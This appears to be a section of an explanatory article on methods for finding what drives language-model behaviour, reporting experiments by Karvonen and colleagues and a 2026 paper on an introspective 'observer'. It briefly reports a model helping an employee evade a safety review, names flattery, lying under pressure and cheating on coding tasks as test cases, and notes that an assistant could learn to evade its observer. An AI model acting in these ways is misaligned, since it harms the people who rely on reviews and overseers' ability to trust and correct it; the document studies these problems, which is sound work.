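In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function generates a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names misled it, since it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs a and b. In another case, a model helped an employee evade a safety review because its instructions included a line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

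Probably nobody would have listed either cause in advance. A thorough investigation cost only about $1.90, and a shorter one with 10 answers per prompt cost about $0.90. Measuring a behaviour before and after an edit is close to measuring a feature's influence, except that the investigator has to think of the feature first. The result shows what drives the behaviour but not whether it should. For randomNum the right answer follows from the code, but a bank that finds its model relying on postcode still needs someone to decide whether that is acceptable.

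The screening step would miss the bank's problem because the postcode-only model gives the right answer for every real applicant, so no answer looks unexpected. Karvonen and colleagues say that users can direct the screening at other kinds of behaviour, but then someone has to specify the kind. Their screening also leaves out anything that happens in fewer than 30% of answers. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 answers, the chance that it appears among 30 answers is 3%.

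The investigator might also fail to think of the cause. Karvonen and colleagues expect a frontier model to find an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses for nearly any unexpected behaviour. They tested this on four behaviours that an interpretability tool had helped to explain. Given only a description of each behaviour, two older Claude models included the published explanation in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the test could use only behaviours that researchers had already explained, so it couldn't cover causes that nobody has recognised.

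Combinations of causes are a problem here too. Suppose a prompt contains the same instruction in three places and any one copy is enough to produce the behaviour. Deleting one copy changes nothing, as with the three copies in the loan file. The system turns its experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and counts a claim as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. It would therefore count the claim for each of the three deletions as false. Each verdict is correct about its own edit, but a reader could easily conclude that the instruction doesn't matter.

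The investigator could delete all three, but a prompt with ten possible causes has 45 pairs to test, far more than 15 experiments allow. Karvonen and colleagues also filter their evaluation data to remove edits that change several factors at once and vague explanations of the form "when A, B and C are present". This makes the remaining claims easier to interpret, and their main conclusions were the same without the filters. However, good results on the filtered data provide little evidence about causes that act only together.

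In a test by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that interpret the model's internal activity did not remove the need to guess. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversations and asked it to predict which claims were true, with or without one of three such tools. They scored the predictions by *AUROC*, the probability that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. One tool describes the activity in words, and the causal link appeared in its descriptions for only 3 of 479 true claims.

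### Training models to predict the effect of edits

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and another on about 40,000, then tested both on a kind of influence that the training hadn't targeted. In the test, a user describes a quarrel, adds an opinion about who is in the wrong and asks for a verdict. The model is then asked whether its verdict would have been different without the opinion.

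Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it correctly answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and wrongly answered yes in 9% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had always answered no, and after training it still answered no in 89% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. Its ratings ranked the cases better than its yes/no answers suggest, so part of the problem was a bias toward answering no.

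Somebody has to suspect that the opinion mattered before asking this question. An open question, such as why the model gave its verdict, could reveal a cause that nobody had suspected. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on open questions. The larger model got better at attributing its answers to planted hints, but the smaller one did not. On other behaviours, the trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong.

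*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses data from the same kind of experiment to train an *observer*, a separate role within a language model that answers questions about the assistant. The observer predicts the probability that the assistant would show a behaviour after an edit, and its reward falls as the squared error grows. If the assistant shows the behaviour in 3 of 10 answers, the squared error is 0 for a prediction of 0.3 and 0.36 for a prediction of 0.9.

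The tests covered problems such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 when it answered immediately, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the same conversations. The edited prompts probably contributed little to this result, because the observer had already reached 0.904 after an earlier training stage that didn't use them. A later stage added the edited prompts and multiple-choice questions together, and it raised the score for answers given after reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of question.

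In these tests, the observer also answered yes/no questions about behaviours that the researchers had chosen, and the paper doesn't evaluate its free-form answers. Even if an observer found an unlisted cause, using its reports to correct the assistant would be risky. The paper advises against training on them because the assistant could learn to evade the observer instead of changing its behaviour.
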